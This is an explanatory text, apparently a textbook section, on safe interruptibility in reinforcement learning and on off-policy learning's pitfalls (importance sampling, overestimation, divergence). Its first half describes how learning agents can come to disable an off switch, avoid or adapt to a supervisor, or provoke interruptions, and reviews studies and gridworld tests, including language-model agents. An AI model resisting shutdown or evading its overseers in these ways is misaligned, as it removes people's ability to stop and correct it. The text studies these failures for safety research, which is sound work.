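Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside, or 1 for the more important task of carrying boxes in from outside. But it rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and a person then has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, which gives it a reward of 0. If we ignore the time it takes to go outside, these interventions lower the average reward for a trip from 1 to 0.5, so the robot can now earn more by sorting boxes.

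The interventions taught the robot to neglect the more important job, even though the designer had set the rewards correctly and the person only wanted to protect the robot. An agent might even learn to disable its stop button if it loses reward whenever someone presses it, or to provoke interruptions if they bring extra reward.

Armstrong had earlier proposed paying the agent a compensatory reward for what it loses through an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong instead treat the interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy. While it lasts, the agent follows an interruption policy, such as stopping or stepping back from an edge, as if it had decided to do so itself. For an agent with policy π, the probability of taking action a in state s becomes

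θ I(s) π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a|s).

Here I(s) is 1 if the designer's rule calls for an interruption in state s and 0 otherwise, and π_INT is the interruption policy. The number θ is the probability that the agent obeys once someone has pressed the button, not how often people press it. Orseau and Armstrong want θ to rise to 1 over time.

They call a policy safely interruptible if it becomes optimal for the original task even when people keep interrupting the agent as it learns. To test this, we can pick any point in the agent's history and ask how much reward it would collect from then on if nobody interrupted it again. The gap between this and the best possible return must shrink to 0 over time for any rule about when to interrupt and any interruption policy, given some suitable schedule for θ.

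A safely interruptible agent therefore acts as if each interruption were the last. The warehouse robot would keep going outside, and people would carry it back in on half of its trips. It would earn less reward than if it stayed inside, and the designer accepts this.

### Two states and a forced action

Orseau and Armstrong use a problem with two states to prove that Sarsa isn't safely interruptible. In the first state, action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second state, while action b gives 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is. In the second state, a gives 1 and b gives 0, and an interruption forces the agent to take b. The discount rate is γ = 0.5.

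Without interruptions, the agent should always take a, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Now suppose that an interruption forces b on at least half of its visits to the second state. Even if it collects a reward of 1 on every later step, taking a in the first state is worth at most

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75.

Always taking b in the first state gives 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. An agent that maximises its reward under these interruptions will therefore stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. Its return stays 0.2 below the best possible return however long it learns, so its policy isn't safely interruptible.

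Sarsa learns this policy. Its update target for a in the first state uses the next action the agent actually takes, which is often the forced b. Its values therefore converge to those of the interrupted agent, at most 1.75 for a and 1.8 for b. Q-learning's target uses the highest value in the second state, which the interruptions don't change. Q-learning's values converge to 2 for a and 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for b, so its greedy action is a.

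The general proof for Q-learning relies on little more than the convergence theorem for its values, because an interrupted policy is simply another behaviour policy. Interruptions change how often the agent tries each action without changing what follows that action. The only requirement on the interruptions is that they leave the agent enough chances to keep exploring.

### Repairing Sarsa

Orseau and Armstrong make Sarsa safely interruptible by changing one term in its update. Their version, which they call Safe-Sarsa, uses the target

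R + γ Q(S′, a′), where a′ is drawn from the agent's own policy π.

The agent may have to carry out a different action in S′, but the target no longer uses that action. When nobody interrupts, a′ is drawn with the same probabilities as the action the agent takes, so the average target is the same as ordinary Sarsa's.

Take the earlier example of a state with two actions worth 10 and 2, and suppose a supervisor forces the worse action on half of the visits. With ε = 0.1, the agent's own policy averages 9.6, so the average future terms are:

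| Method | Future term |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 |
| Safe-Sarsa | 9.6 |
| Sarsa | 0.5 × 9.6 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.8 |

Safe-Sarsa learns values that leave out the supervisor's changes to its actions but still account for its own exploration. With a fixed ε, it should therefore still take the detour on the cliff grid. If ε instead decays to zero, as Orseau and Armstrong's theorem assumes, Safe-Sarsa reaches the same optimal values as Q-learning.

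They also show that an idealised agent, which learns to act optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible in a weaker sense. Its average shortfall over time goes to 0, although individual shortfalls may not. They offer this as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because it would lower the agent's expected reward. The agent in the proof can't be built, and they say it is unclear whether every learning algorithm can easily be made safely interruptible, giving methods that search directly for a good policy as an example.

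### A supervisor who never misses

These results require θ to stay below 1 while the agent learns, because a supervisor who always blocks an action prevents the agent from learning its value. On one of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, θ is 1 − c′/log t after t steps, where c′ is a constant between 0 and 1. With c′ = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. On their other schedule, θ is 1 − c′/√n after n visits to a state, and with the same c′ the agent would ignore 1% after 10,000 visits. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster.

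On the cliff grid, a supervisor who catches every mistake can leave Q-learning still preferring to step into the cliff. Suppose the supervisor replaces every step into the cliff with a step up, the table starts with zeros, and Q-learning updates the value of the action carried out. The agent never carries out "down" on the edge row above the cliff, so the value of "down" there stays at 0. The values it does update become negative, so "down" always looks best. Whenever the agent acts greedily there, it chooses "down" and the supervisor moves it up to the middle row.

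From the middle row, stepping down again has a value of −1 + 0 = −1, while going right has a value of about −2. The agent therefore spends most of its time moving up and down between the two rows. If the supervisor left, the agent would walk off the cliff.

A designer could prevent this by giving steps off the cliff very low starting values. If the agent has to learn about the cliff from experience instead, the supervisor must let it fall sometimes.

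### Several learners at once

Interruptions cause another problem when several agents learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose a little for driving too close to the car in front. Adam, in the first car, sometimes takes control and brakes, which slows both cars. But he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and Adam can no longer brake even when there is snow on the road.

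Giving each car an algorithm that is safely interruptible on its own wouldn't solve this, because Adam's braking is part of the environment Bob's car learns from. The best policy for one car also depends on what the other does, so "optimal" no longer has a fixed meaning. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define safe interruptibility in terms of single updates. The agents must keep exploring, and given the current state, action and values, how an update changes the values must not depend on how often people interrupt.

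Q-learning meets this condition if each agent can see what all the agents did and stores values for their joint actions. Ordinary Sarsa doesn't meet it, because its update includes an action from the interrupted policy. A version of Sarsa that samples that action from the agent's own policy does.

When several agents learn together and each stores values only for its own actions, interruptions can change what even Q-learning learns. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and get a reward only if they match. Suppose the second agent prefers 1 and interruptions force it to choose 1. The first agent then gets a reward for choosing 0 only if the second picks 0 while exploring and isn't interrupted. This happens with probability (ε/2)(1 − θ), where ε is the exploration rate and θ is the probability of an interruption. With ε = 0.1, that is 5% without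 interruptions and 2.5% with θ = 0.5. The first agent's values don't account for the second agent's action, so it learns a lower value for 0 when the reward becomes rarer.

The fix is to tell every agent when any of them is interrupted, and to discard those steps. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that removing interrupted steps can bias learning. For example, if every step into and out of some state disappears from the data, the agent will treat that state as unreachable. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that discarding the steps doesn't bias the updates under their assumptions, which again require that interruptions sometimes fail.

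### The off switch and the whisky

Leike and colleagues compared the two kinds of learning on two small grids. In their off-switch grid, an agent walks through a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. A square in a narrow corridor has a 50% chance of stopping the agent and holding it there until the episode ends, after 100 steps. The agent can prevent this by first stepping on a button, but this detour makes the route longer.

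The agent loses only 4 points by pressing the button, but if it is interrupted, it misses the goal reward and ends up with −100 points. An agent that maximises its reward will therefore press the button. The designers want it to leave the button alone, so their safety score counts only the reward from episodes without an interruption. By that measure, the direct route is 4 points better than pressing the button.

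In the other grid, drinking whisky raises the agent's exploration rate and makes the gold hard to reach. The designers want the agent to take this change in its behaviour into account. Q-learning ignores such changes, which helps it on the off-switch grid but hurts it on this one.

Leike and colleagues used two methods based on neural networks. Rainbow is an off-policy method that extends Q-learning, and A2C is an on-policy method that adjusts its policy directly. They trained each for 1 million steps with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst five runs of each. This greatly reduced the variance, since A2C was sometimes unstable, but the published averages therefore describe only the more successful runs.

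On the off-switch grid, A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts. But Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow's program to get this result. During an interruption, the agent tries to go left but the grid carries out "up" instead, so the agent stays in the interruption square. The changed program updated the value of "up" rather than "left". Otherwise, Rainbow would have learned that going left often fails there, as if the corridor were faulty.

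"AI Safety Gridworlds" doesn't test A2C on the whisky grid, because the whisky raises the exploration rate of an ε-greedy policy and A2C doesn't use one. It compares ordinary Rainbow with a version that uses Sarsa's update instead. The Sarsa version learned to avoid the whisky, while ordinary Rainbow drank it and earned less. This comparison shows the effect of learning on-policy more clearly than comparing Rainbow with A2C, because those two algorithms differ in many other ways.

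Leike and colleagues computed Rainbow's target from a single step to keep it fully off-policy. Rainbow normally uses the rewards of several consecutive steps, so its target partly reflects the actions the agent took. With three steps, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky, which supports the same explanation.

### The action chosen and the action carried out

Langlois and Everitt (2021) argue in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that the labels "on-policy" and "off-policy" don't explain these results. When something modifies the agent's actions, Sarsa has two versions that behave differently.

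Langlois and Everitt extend the usual description of a learning problem (states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities) with a function P_A(a|π, s), the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. The agent's policy π is the virtual policy, and the rule its executed actions follow is the empirical policy. In an ordinary problem the two are the same.

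The function can represent a supervisor, a broken motor or random noise. It can also depend on the whole policy, so it can represent an overseer who inspects the policy before letting the agent act. This makes it more general than Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions.

They then compare four objectives that a learning method might pursue:

| Objective | What it uses to judge an action | Method |
|---|---|---|
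| Bellman optimality | The best next action in the table | Q-learning |
| Virtual policy value | The next action the agent's policy would choose | Virtual Sarsa |
| Empirical policy value | The next action carried out | Empirical Sarsa |
| Reward maximisation | Only the total reward of whole policies | Evolution strategies |

Evolution strategies try out many variations of a policy and move towards those that earn the most. All four objectives lead to an optimal policy when nothing modifies the agent's actions. When something does, the first two still give the policy that would be best without the modifications. Virtual Sarsa works like Safe-Sarsa, since it draws the next action from the agent's own policy.

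Empirical Sarsa accounts for modifications to later actions but not to the current one. In the state with actions worth 10 and 2, it still prefers the action worth 10, even if the supervisor is likely to replace it. One step earlier, its value estimates include the average result of the replacements, so it may avoid that state. It can therefore learn to avoid a supervisor, but it has no incentive to change its current choice so that the supervisor will let it through. Reward maximisation can lead to both behaviours. In another environment that Langlois and Everitt built, where an overseer could block the agent, pure reward maximisation adapted the policy to the overseer.

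Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the optimal values of the unmodified problem if the agent carries out every action in every state infinitely often. For virtual Sarsa, the policy must also become greedy. They note that an ε-greedy policy may not explore enough when something modifies its actions, as with the supervisor who never misses. The proofs assume that the values are stored in a table, so they don't cover Rainbow.

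Empirical Sarsa converges under similar conditions, but only if its equations have a solution, which they sometimes don't. Langlois and Everitt give an example with γ = 0.9 in which an agent can stop with a reward of 2, stop with a reward of −2, or continue with a reward of 1 and choose again. If the policy is certain to continue, the modification makes the agent stop with −2 instead.

If the agent might stop for 2 and will never stop for −2, continuing is worth at least 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the greedy policy always continues. But once the agent is certain to continue, continuing is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and stopping for 2 is better. No policy is greedy with respect to its own values, so the method has nothing to converge to.

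Langlois and Everitt also trained all four methods on versions of Leike and colleagues' two grids, for at least 10 million steps in at least 10 runs each:

| Method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No method did what the designers wanted on both grids. The two versions of Sarsa gave opposite results, although Langlois and Everitt count both as on-policy.

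Langlois and Everitt changed both grids slightly. Their whisky grid was smaller, so they made the drunk agent's random moves tend away from the gold. On the off-switch grid they used a fixed step size, because averaging over all visits was extremely slow to learn how much reward a permanent interruption loses. Virtual Sarsa's runs sometimes switched between strategies on that grid, which they attribute to the fixed step size, so its result there is a little less certain than it appears in the table.

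To predict what Sarsa will learn, we have to know which next action its program puts into the update target. The labels "on-policy" and "off-policy" aren't enough, because "the policy the agent follows" could mean either the actions it chooses or the actions it carries out. If it means the actions carried out, virtual Sarsa is off-policy, since it estimates the value of a policy that the agent can't fully carry out. We could then use the labels to predict the results for Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa, but only after choosing that definition.

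### Which changes belong to the world?

Which action the program records as the one being updated can also change the result, even for Q-learning. Suppose again that a supervisor replaces the better action, worth 10, with the worse one, worth 2, on half of the visits. If the program records the action carried out, Q-learning learns values of 10 and 2. If it records the action chosen, the better action leads to 10 half the time and 2 the other half, so Q-learning learns a value of 6 for it, treating the supervisor like the wind on the cliff grid.

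Now suppose the agent can either continue to this state, with a reward of −1, or leave for a reward of 8. With the same algorithm and the same events, its choice depends on which actions are recorded. If the executed actions are recorded, continuing is worth 9, so the agent continues as if there were no supervisor. If the chosen actions are recorded, continuing is worth only 5, so the agent leaves.

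A designer can get the right behaviour on both of Leike and colleagues' grids by choosing which action's value Q-learning updates. On the off-switch grid, it should update the value of the action carried out, so that it ignores the interruption. On the whisky grid, it should update the value of the action the agent chose before the whisky interfered. Q-learning then treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. Langlois and Everitt note that this works only if the modification depends only on the state and the agent's action probabilities in that state. An overseer who inspects the whole policy doesn't meet this condition.

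The agent can't tell from its data whether it should plan around having its actions replaced, because a supervisor and a broken motor can replace them in the same way. The answer depends on what the designer wants. A robot should plan around a motor that will stay broken, since otherwise it will keep choosing movements it can't make, but it shouldn't plan around a person who wants to be able to stop it.

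Some overrides exist only during training, such as a safety driver who keeps a car on the road. An agent that allows for these can become less careful. Suppose the supervisor on the cliff grid again turns every step off the edge row into a step up, and the table already contains the correct low values for falling. In the edge square six moves from the goal, empirical Sarsa with ε = 0.1 would average

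0.925 × (−6) + 0.075 × (−8) = −6.15,

compared with −8.775 without the supervisor. Over the ten edge squares, stray moves now cost about 1.5 points in total, less than the 2 points for moving up a row. Empirical Sarsa should therefore learn to walk along the edge. If the supervisor then left while the agent was still exploring, it would fall about once every three episodes until it had learned to stay away.

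Virtual Sarsa would keep its detour in this case, because its target still includes the steps off the cliff that the agent would have taken without the supervisor. Q-learning would take the edge route with or without her. An agent that ignores the supervisor when learning therefore doesn't rely on her help, but whether its route is safe without her depends on what else is included in its values, such as its own steps off the cliff.

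### Interruptions in current systems

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes interruptibility as a principle for AI agents, which says that people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent should not be able to tamper with the means of doing so. It recommends placing these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. This is meant to keep the agent from disabling them. Safe interruptibility is the separate requirement that the agent not learn to try.

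Researchers now also use the two grids to test language models. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash write out complete sequences of moves. After each group of three episodes, the model reviewed the rewards and a simple warning for each dangerous step, then rewrote its own plain-language rules. The rules carried over to the next group, but the model did not change. Each test had three such rounds and three random seeds.

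On the off-switch grid, Claude learned from the warnings to take the direct 8-step route, which gives 42 points if nothing interrupts it. Without warnings, it took the 12-step route over the button, which gives 38 points, even when it could review its rewards. Gemini's results are harder to interpret because in the final round it didn't press the button with warnings but rarely pressed it without them either, and its returns varied widely.

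Both models learned to avoid the whisky after one round, with or without warnings, because they could detect the problem from the lost reward alone. Versions that couldn't revise their rules kept drinking it and averaged about 1 point instead of 44. These agents have no table of values and no update target, so the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa doesn't explain their behaviour. Claude left the off switch alone because a warning marked the button as dangerous, whereas Q-learning leaves it alone without a warning.

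Even an agent that hasn't learned to resist interruptions may behave badly after one ends. Conrad, Panda and colleagues studied this in simulated drones in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026). A safety system or a remote pilot may temporarily take over a drone to avoid a collision. The drone's sensors don't show all the surrounding traffic, so its neural network keeps a running memory of what it has observed. During an override, this memory keeps changing in response to manoeuvres that the network didn't choose.

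Conrad and colleagues model the problem by extending Langlois and Everitt's model to an agent that sees only part of the state. They found that interruptions made information about the task harder to recover from the network's memory and raised the risk of a collision after the network regained control. They designed three networks that take the interruption into account. Compared with a standard network with memory, the best had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions and 69% fewer mission failures caused by interruptions. It performed no worse on flights without interruptions.

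## Why use off-policy learning at all, and what can go wrong with it?

Q-learning's update target doesn't depend on whether the learner or a supervisor chose the next action. Q-learning can therefore learn from old experience, from other people's records, and from a controller that takes fewer risks than the policy it is learning about. But off-policy estimates can be very noisy, and they can grow without limit when a formula or neural network replaces the table of values.

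### Reusing old experience

An agent that updates its values once after each step and then discards the step wastes much of what it could learn. Replay avoids this waste. The agent stores each step in a buffer as a state, action, reward and next state, then updates its values using earlier steps drawn from the buffer (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025, *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²*).

Replay can reduce the number of accidents an agent needs in order to learn. On the cliff grid, with α = 0.1 and all values starting at 0, the first fall lowers the value of the fatal move only to −10. If the agent replays that fall and the start state's value stays at 0, the move's value drops to −65 after ten updates in total and to −90 after 22. Without replay, the agent would have to make the same fatal move 22 times to reach −90.

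Sarsa can't use replay as easily as Q-learning, because its update also needs the next action, and the stored one came from an older policy. Suppose ε has fallen from 0.3 to 0.01 since the agent filled its buffer. In the edge square six moves from the goal, the four actions have optimal values of −6, −8, −8 and −113. The step off the cliff is the stored next action in 7.5% of the old records for that square, although the agent now takes it only 0.25% of the time. Sarsa's future terms from the buffer therefore average −14.3, but the correct average for the current policy is −6.3. Q-learning's future term is −6 whether the records are old or new. Expected Sarsa can also use the buffer, because it calculates the average from the current policy's probabilities and ignores the stored next action.

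### Learning without acting

A learner can also work entirely from someone else's records. In offline reinforcement learning, as Rawat describes it, the analyst wants a policy with a high value but has only a fixed log and can't change the choices that produced it. A hospital or a power station may have years of such logs and good reasons not to let an untrained learner experiment.

The drawback of learning only from a log is that the learner can't test its estimates. Suppose the log for some state contains only one action, worth 5, and a neural network estimates that another action is worth 9 when it would actually lose 100 points. An agent that acts would try the second action once and correct the estimate, but an offline learner has no data to correct it. Q-learning takes the maximum, so it values the state at 9 and passes the error back to earlier states. One way to limit the damage is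 to restrict the target policy to actions that are common in the log.

Records can also mislead when they leave out the reason for an action. Rawat notes that choices in observational data often correlate with unobserved causes of the outcome. Suppose a driver slows down whenever she sees ice. If the log records her speed but not the ice, slow driving will appear together with accidents, and a learner may wrongly conclude that driving fast is safer, an error that more data of the same kind won't correct.

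### Letting a cautious policy collect the data

Off-policy learning has its own safety advantage because the agent doesn't have to follow the policy it is learning about. Suppose a controller on the cliff grid chooses at random among the moves that don't lead into the cliff. It wanders for a long time but never falls. Q-learning can use these moves to learn the values of the 13-step route along the edge, as long as the maximum in its update covers only the moves the controller allows. An on-policy learner would instead estimate the values of the controller's random policy.

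If the maximum also includes the forbidden moves, their values stay at 0 and the method fails as it does with the supervisor who never misses. The designer therefore has to know in advance which moves are dangerous and build that knowledge into both the controller and the update.

Collecting the data safely also doesn't make the learned policy safe. If the agent then explores along the edge with all four moves allowed and ε = 0.1, it will fall as often as any other Q-learning agent there.

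Sutton and Barto see a further use for off-policy learning in agents that learn many things at once. A person can learn to predict how long it will take to walk home and how likely a basketball shot is to succeed. Each prediction assumes a different way of behaving, but the person has only one stream of experience to learn from. One behaviour policy can't match all these target policies, although it may overlap with many of them.

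### Importance sampling

Before a new policy controls a real machine, a designer may want to estimate the policy's return from the old policy's records. The average of the recorded returns estimates the old policy's return. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving more weight to episodes that the new policy would produce more often than the old one would.

The weight of an episode is the probability of its actions under the target policy π, divided by their probability under the behaviour policy b:

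ρ = [π(A_1|S_1)/b(A_1|S_1)] × [π(A_2|S_2)/b(A_2|S_2)] × …

The environment's own probabilities would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel, and the designer doesn't need to know them.

Suppose a delivery driver turns left at a junction on 80% of trips, for 10 points, and right on the other 20%, for 20 points. We want the value of a policy that turns each way half the time, which is 15. A left turn gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a right turn 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Ordinary importance sampling multiplies each return by its weight and divides the total by the number of trips. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead. The results for ten trips depend on how many right turns happen to be in the sample:

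| Right turns in ten trips | Plain average | Ordinary | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 10.6 | 13.1 |
| 2 | 12 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 13 | 19.4 | 16.3 |

The ordinary estimate is right on average but varies a lot. The weighted estimate is biased when there are few trips (after a single trip, it equals that trip's return), but the bias disappears as the data grow. Sutton and Barto strongly prefer the weighted estimate in practice because its variance is usually much lower.

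The variance grows with the length of the episode because the weights multiply. If the driver passes ten such junctions and turns right at all of them, the trip's weight is 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500. The average weight is always 1, but its variance is 1.5625ⁿ − 1 for n junctions:

| Junctions per trip | Standard deviation of the weight | Trips needed to estimate the average weight to within about 0.1 |
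|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 56 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 830 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 8,600 |
| 20 | 87 | 750,000 |

Even two very similar policies are unlikely to choose all the same actions over a long episode. An ε-greedy agent with four moves and ε = 0.1 makes 13 greedy moves in a row with probability 0.36, so about a third of its episodes would be useful for judging the greedy policy on a 13-step route. For a 100-step route, the probability is about 0.0004, and each useful episode would get a weight of about 2,400.

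The variance can even be infinite. Sutton and Barto's example has one state with two actions. "Right" ends the episode with no reward. "Left" returns to the same state with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends the episode with a reward of 1. The target policy always goes left, so its value is exactly 1. The behaviour policy picks each action half the time. An episode in which the agent returns k times and then collects the reward has probability 0.45ᵏ × 0.05 and weight 2ᵏ⁺¹. It contributes 0.2 × 1.8ᵏ to the average squared estimate, and these contributions grow with k, so their sum is infinite. In ten simulated runs, the ordinary estimates still hadn't settled on 1 after millions of episodes. The weighted estimate would be exactly 1 from the first episode that ended with a left move.

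Q-learning doesn't need these weights because it uses the reward from only one step. It updates the value of an action the agent has already taken, and the rest of the target comes from the table. Methods that add up rewards over several steps need a correction because the later actions come from the behaviour policy, as they did in the three-step version of Rainbow that avoided the whisky. Sutton and Barto describe a multi-step method called tree backup that needs no weights, because it averages over the target policy's choices at every step.

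### Values that are too high

Q-learning's maximum also tends to overestimate values, which is the winner's curse that G-learning was designed to reduce. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, but each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The larger estimate is −1 only if both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 1, so it averages 0.5. With ten such actions, the largest estimate averages almost 1.

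Sutton and Barto show how this can mislead an agent. From the start state, the agent can go right, which ends the episode with 0 points, or left, to a state with many actions whose rewards vary widely around an average of −0.1, so going left is always a mistake. But after a few tries, some of those actions look good by chance, and Q-learning uses the highest estimate as the value of that state. Over 10,000 runs with ε = 0.1, Q-learning strongly favoured going left at first, and even in the long run it went left about 5% more often than it should have.

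The error arises because Q-learning uses the same samples to choose the best action and to estimate its value. Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two tables and tosses a coin on each step to decide which one to update. If the coin picks Q₁, the update is

Q₁(S, A) ← Q₁(S, A) + α[R + γ Q₂(S′, a\*) − Q₁(S, A)], where a\* is the action with the highest Q₁(S′, a).

Q₁ chooses the action and Q₂ supplies its value. If their errors are independent, Q₂ is no more likely to overestimate an action because Q₁ does. In the example with two worthless actions, the average estimate is 0, the correct value. In Sutton and Barto's test, Double Q-learning was almost unaffected by overestimation. It needs twice the memory of Q-learning but no more computation per step. Its estimate of the best value can be slightly low, because Q₁ doesn't always choose the best action.

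Sarsa can also overestimate action values, because an ε-greedy agent picks the action that looks best on most steps. Both Sarsa and Expected Sarsa have double versions that address this. When an agent can act, overestimation partly corrects itself, since the agent tries the overrated action and gets a lower return than it estimated. Near a cliff, this may mean falling off. An offline learner can't test its estimates this way because its data are fixed, so the bias is more serious.

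### Values that grow without limit

Noise and bias make value estimates inaccurate, but the estimates can also diverge to infinity. Sutton and Barto's simplest example has two states, called X and Y here, and a single weight w. X has an estimated value of w, and Y has 2w. From X, the agent always moves to Y and receives a reward of 0.

Suppose w = 10, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1. The values of X and Y are then 10 and 20, so the target for X is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, and X looks undervalued. The update raises w by a tenth of the difference, to 10.98. This also raises the value of Y, to 21.96. The next time the agent makes the same move, the gap is larger than before, and w rises to 12.06. In general, each update multiplies w by

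1 + α(2γ − 1) = 1.098.

After 50 updates w is above 1,000, and after 100 it is above 100,000. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it. The weight grows whenever γ is above 0.5. In a table, where X and Y have separate entries, the value of X would rise to 19.8 and stay there.

An on-policy agent would be safe here because it must leave Y each time it moves there from X, and the update for leaving Y reduces Y's inflated estimate. Suppose the episode ends after Y with a reward of 0. The target for Y is then 0, so the update multiplies w by 0.6. Together, the two updates multiply w by 1.098 × 0.6 ≈ 0.66, so w shrinks towards 0, the correct value.

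With off-policy data, the second update may be missing, because the behaviour policy may leave Y by an action that the target policy never takes, and importance sampling gives that step a weight of 0. Even if some updates for Y remain, with these numbers w still grows if there are six or more updates for X for every update for Y.

A larger example, published by Leemon Baird in 1995, has seven states and eight weights. All rewards are 0, and the weights can represent the correct values exactly. The target policy always takes an action that leads to the seventh state, while the behaviour policy usually takes another action, which leads to one of the other six. The weights still diverge at every step size, even if the updates use exact averages instead of random samples. They converge if each state is updated in proportion to how often the target policy would visit it.

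Combining function approximation, off-policy data, and bootstrapping (using existing estimates in the update target) is dangerous, and Sutton and Barto call the three the "deadly triad". Any two can be combined safely. Large problems need function approximation, and giving up bootstrapping requires more memory and usually slows learning, so they consider giving up off-policy learning. For an agent that only has to learn one good policy, they suggest using Sarsa instead of Q-learning. That isn't possible when the data are already fixed or when the agent has to learn about many policies at once.

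### What the usual repairs do

Practitioners usually keep all three elements and modify the algorithm. Liu and colleagues list replay buffers, target networks, projection and regularisation among the common changes. A target network is a slowly changing copy of the weights that supplies the future term. Projection keeps the weights within a preset limit, and regularisation pulls them towards 0 on every update. DQN, which learned to play Atari video games in 2015, combined a neural network with replay and a target network.

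We can apply some of these changes to the example with X and Y:

| Change | Effect on w |
|---|---|
| None | Grows by 9.8% per update |
| Target network, refreshed after w has settled | Almost doubles with each refresh |
| Projection | Grows until it reaches the limit |
| Regularisation, subtracting 0.2w per update | Shrinks by about 10% per update |
| One update for Y after each update for X | Shrinks by about 34% per pair |

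A target network only delays the problem here. While the copied weight stays at 10, the value of Y in the target stays at 20, so w settles at 19.8. After the next refresh it rises to 39.2. Regularisation leads to the correct answer only because the true values are 0, and in other tasks it would make the estimates too small. Replay helps if the buffer contains enough steps out of Y, but it can't supply steps that the behaviour policy never took.

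Researchers have also designed methods with stronger guarantees. Gradient-TD methods follow the slope of a fixed measure of error and, in theory, stay stable with off-policy data. On Baird's example, one of them quickly reduced that measure almost to 0, but after 1,000 steps its values were still far from correct. Emphatic-TD methods weight states differently so that the updates match an on-policy distribution. In theory they converge on Baird's example, but Sutton and Barto found the variance so high that it was almost impossible to get consistent results.

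### Sarsa can oscillate

Sarsa avoids the mismatch in these examples, but it doesn't always converge when states share weights. Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, use a small example that Geoffrey Gordon published in 1996. The agent first chooses "up" or "down", and neither action gives a reward. "Up" leads to a state where it loses 2 points, and "down" leads to a state where it loses 1. The two starting actions have separate weights, but the two later states share one, so they always have the same estimated value.

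With ε = 0.1, an agent that prefers "up" takes it in 95% of episodes, so the shared value moves towards 0.95 × (−2) + 0.05 × (−1) = −1.95. If the agent prefers "down", the shared value moves towards −1.05. The shared value is the update target for both starting actions, so their values end up nearly equal, and a small random difference determines which one the agent prefers. When the preference changes, the shared value starts moving towards the other level. Gordon called this chattering. Reducing the step size over time only slows the chattering down.

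*Does DQN Learn?* (2022) describes the cause as a resting point exactly on the boundary between two greedy policies, and shows that the weights in this example remain bounded. Gordon had proved a more general result in 2001 for a version of Sarsa that changes its policy only between episodes. There are only finitely many ε-greedy policies, each with its own approximate values, so the weights can only move among them.

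Staying bounded doesn't make the agent good at the task. In this example, Gordon's region includes the policy that prefers the wrong action and loses 0.9 points more per episode on average, although Sutton and Barto describe the region as near the best solution. Q-learning would do no better, because the two later states offer only one action each. The maximum action value there is the value of the next action taken, so with the same ε-greedy behaviour both methods make identical updates. The oscillation comes from the shared weight and the changing policy, not from learning on-policy.

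Zhang and colleagues analysed the usual form of Sarsa, which can change its policy after every step. They used projection to keep the weights inside a large ball and proved that the weights end up in a region that may be much smaller than the ball. The proof requires the rewards to be small compared with how sharply the policy reacts to changes in the weights. It also covers only policies that change smoothly, which excludes ε-greedy.

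When Zhang and colleagues tested Sarsa on Gordon's example with a nearly greedy policy, it chattered. The chattering stopped when they divided all rewards by ten. When they multiplied the rewards by four, Sarsa kept chattering but didn't diverge, although their theorem no longer ruled out divergence. They show single runs because averaging several can cancel out the peaks and valleys. They also acknowledge that their theorem limits the size of the weights but doesn't show that the resulting policy is good.

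### Does Q-learning have to diverge?

Sarsa's weights stay in a small region on some problems, while Q-learning's can go to infinity, as in Baird's example. Zhang and colleagues considered this contrast their most important result. But the behaviour policy in Baird's example is fixed in advance, whereas an ordinary Q-learning agent mostly acts on its own estimates. In 2018 Sutton and Barto wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had seen Q-learning diverge with ε-greedy behaviour, but that no theory explained why.

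Sean Meyn supplied much of that theory in 2024, and Liu and colleagues extended it a year later. Both results concern linear Q-learning, in which each action value is a weighted sum of features. They use no replay, target network, projection or regularisation. The agent does have to choose its actions with a particular ε-softmax policy:

b(a|s) = ε/|A| + (1 − ε) e^{κQ(s, a)} / Σ_c e^{κQ(s, c)}

As under ε-greedy, the agent sometimes picks an action at random. Otherwise it favours actions with higher values, and more strongly when κ is larger. Once the weights exceed a certain size, κ shrinks in inverse proportion to their size. Doubling all the weights then doubles the action values but leaves the probabilities the same.

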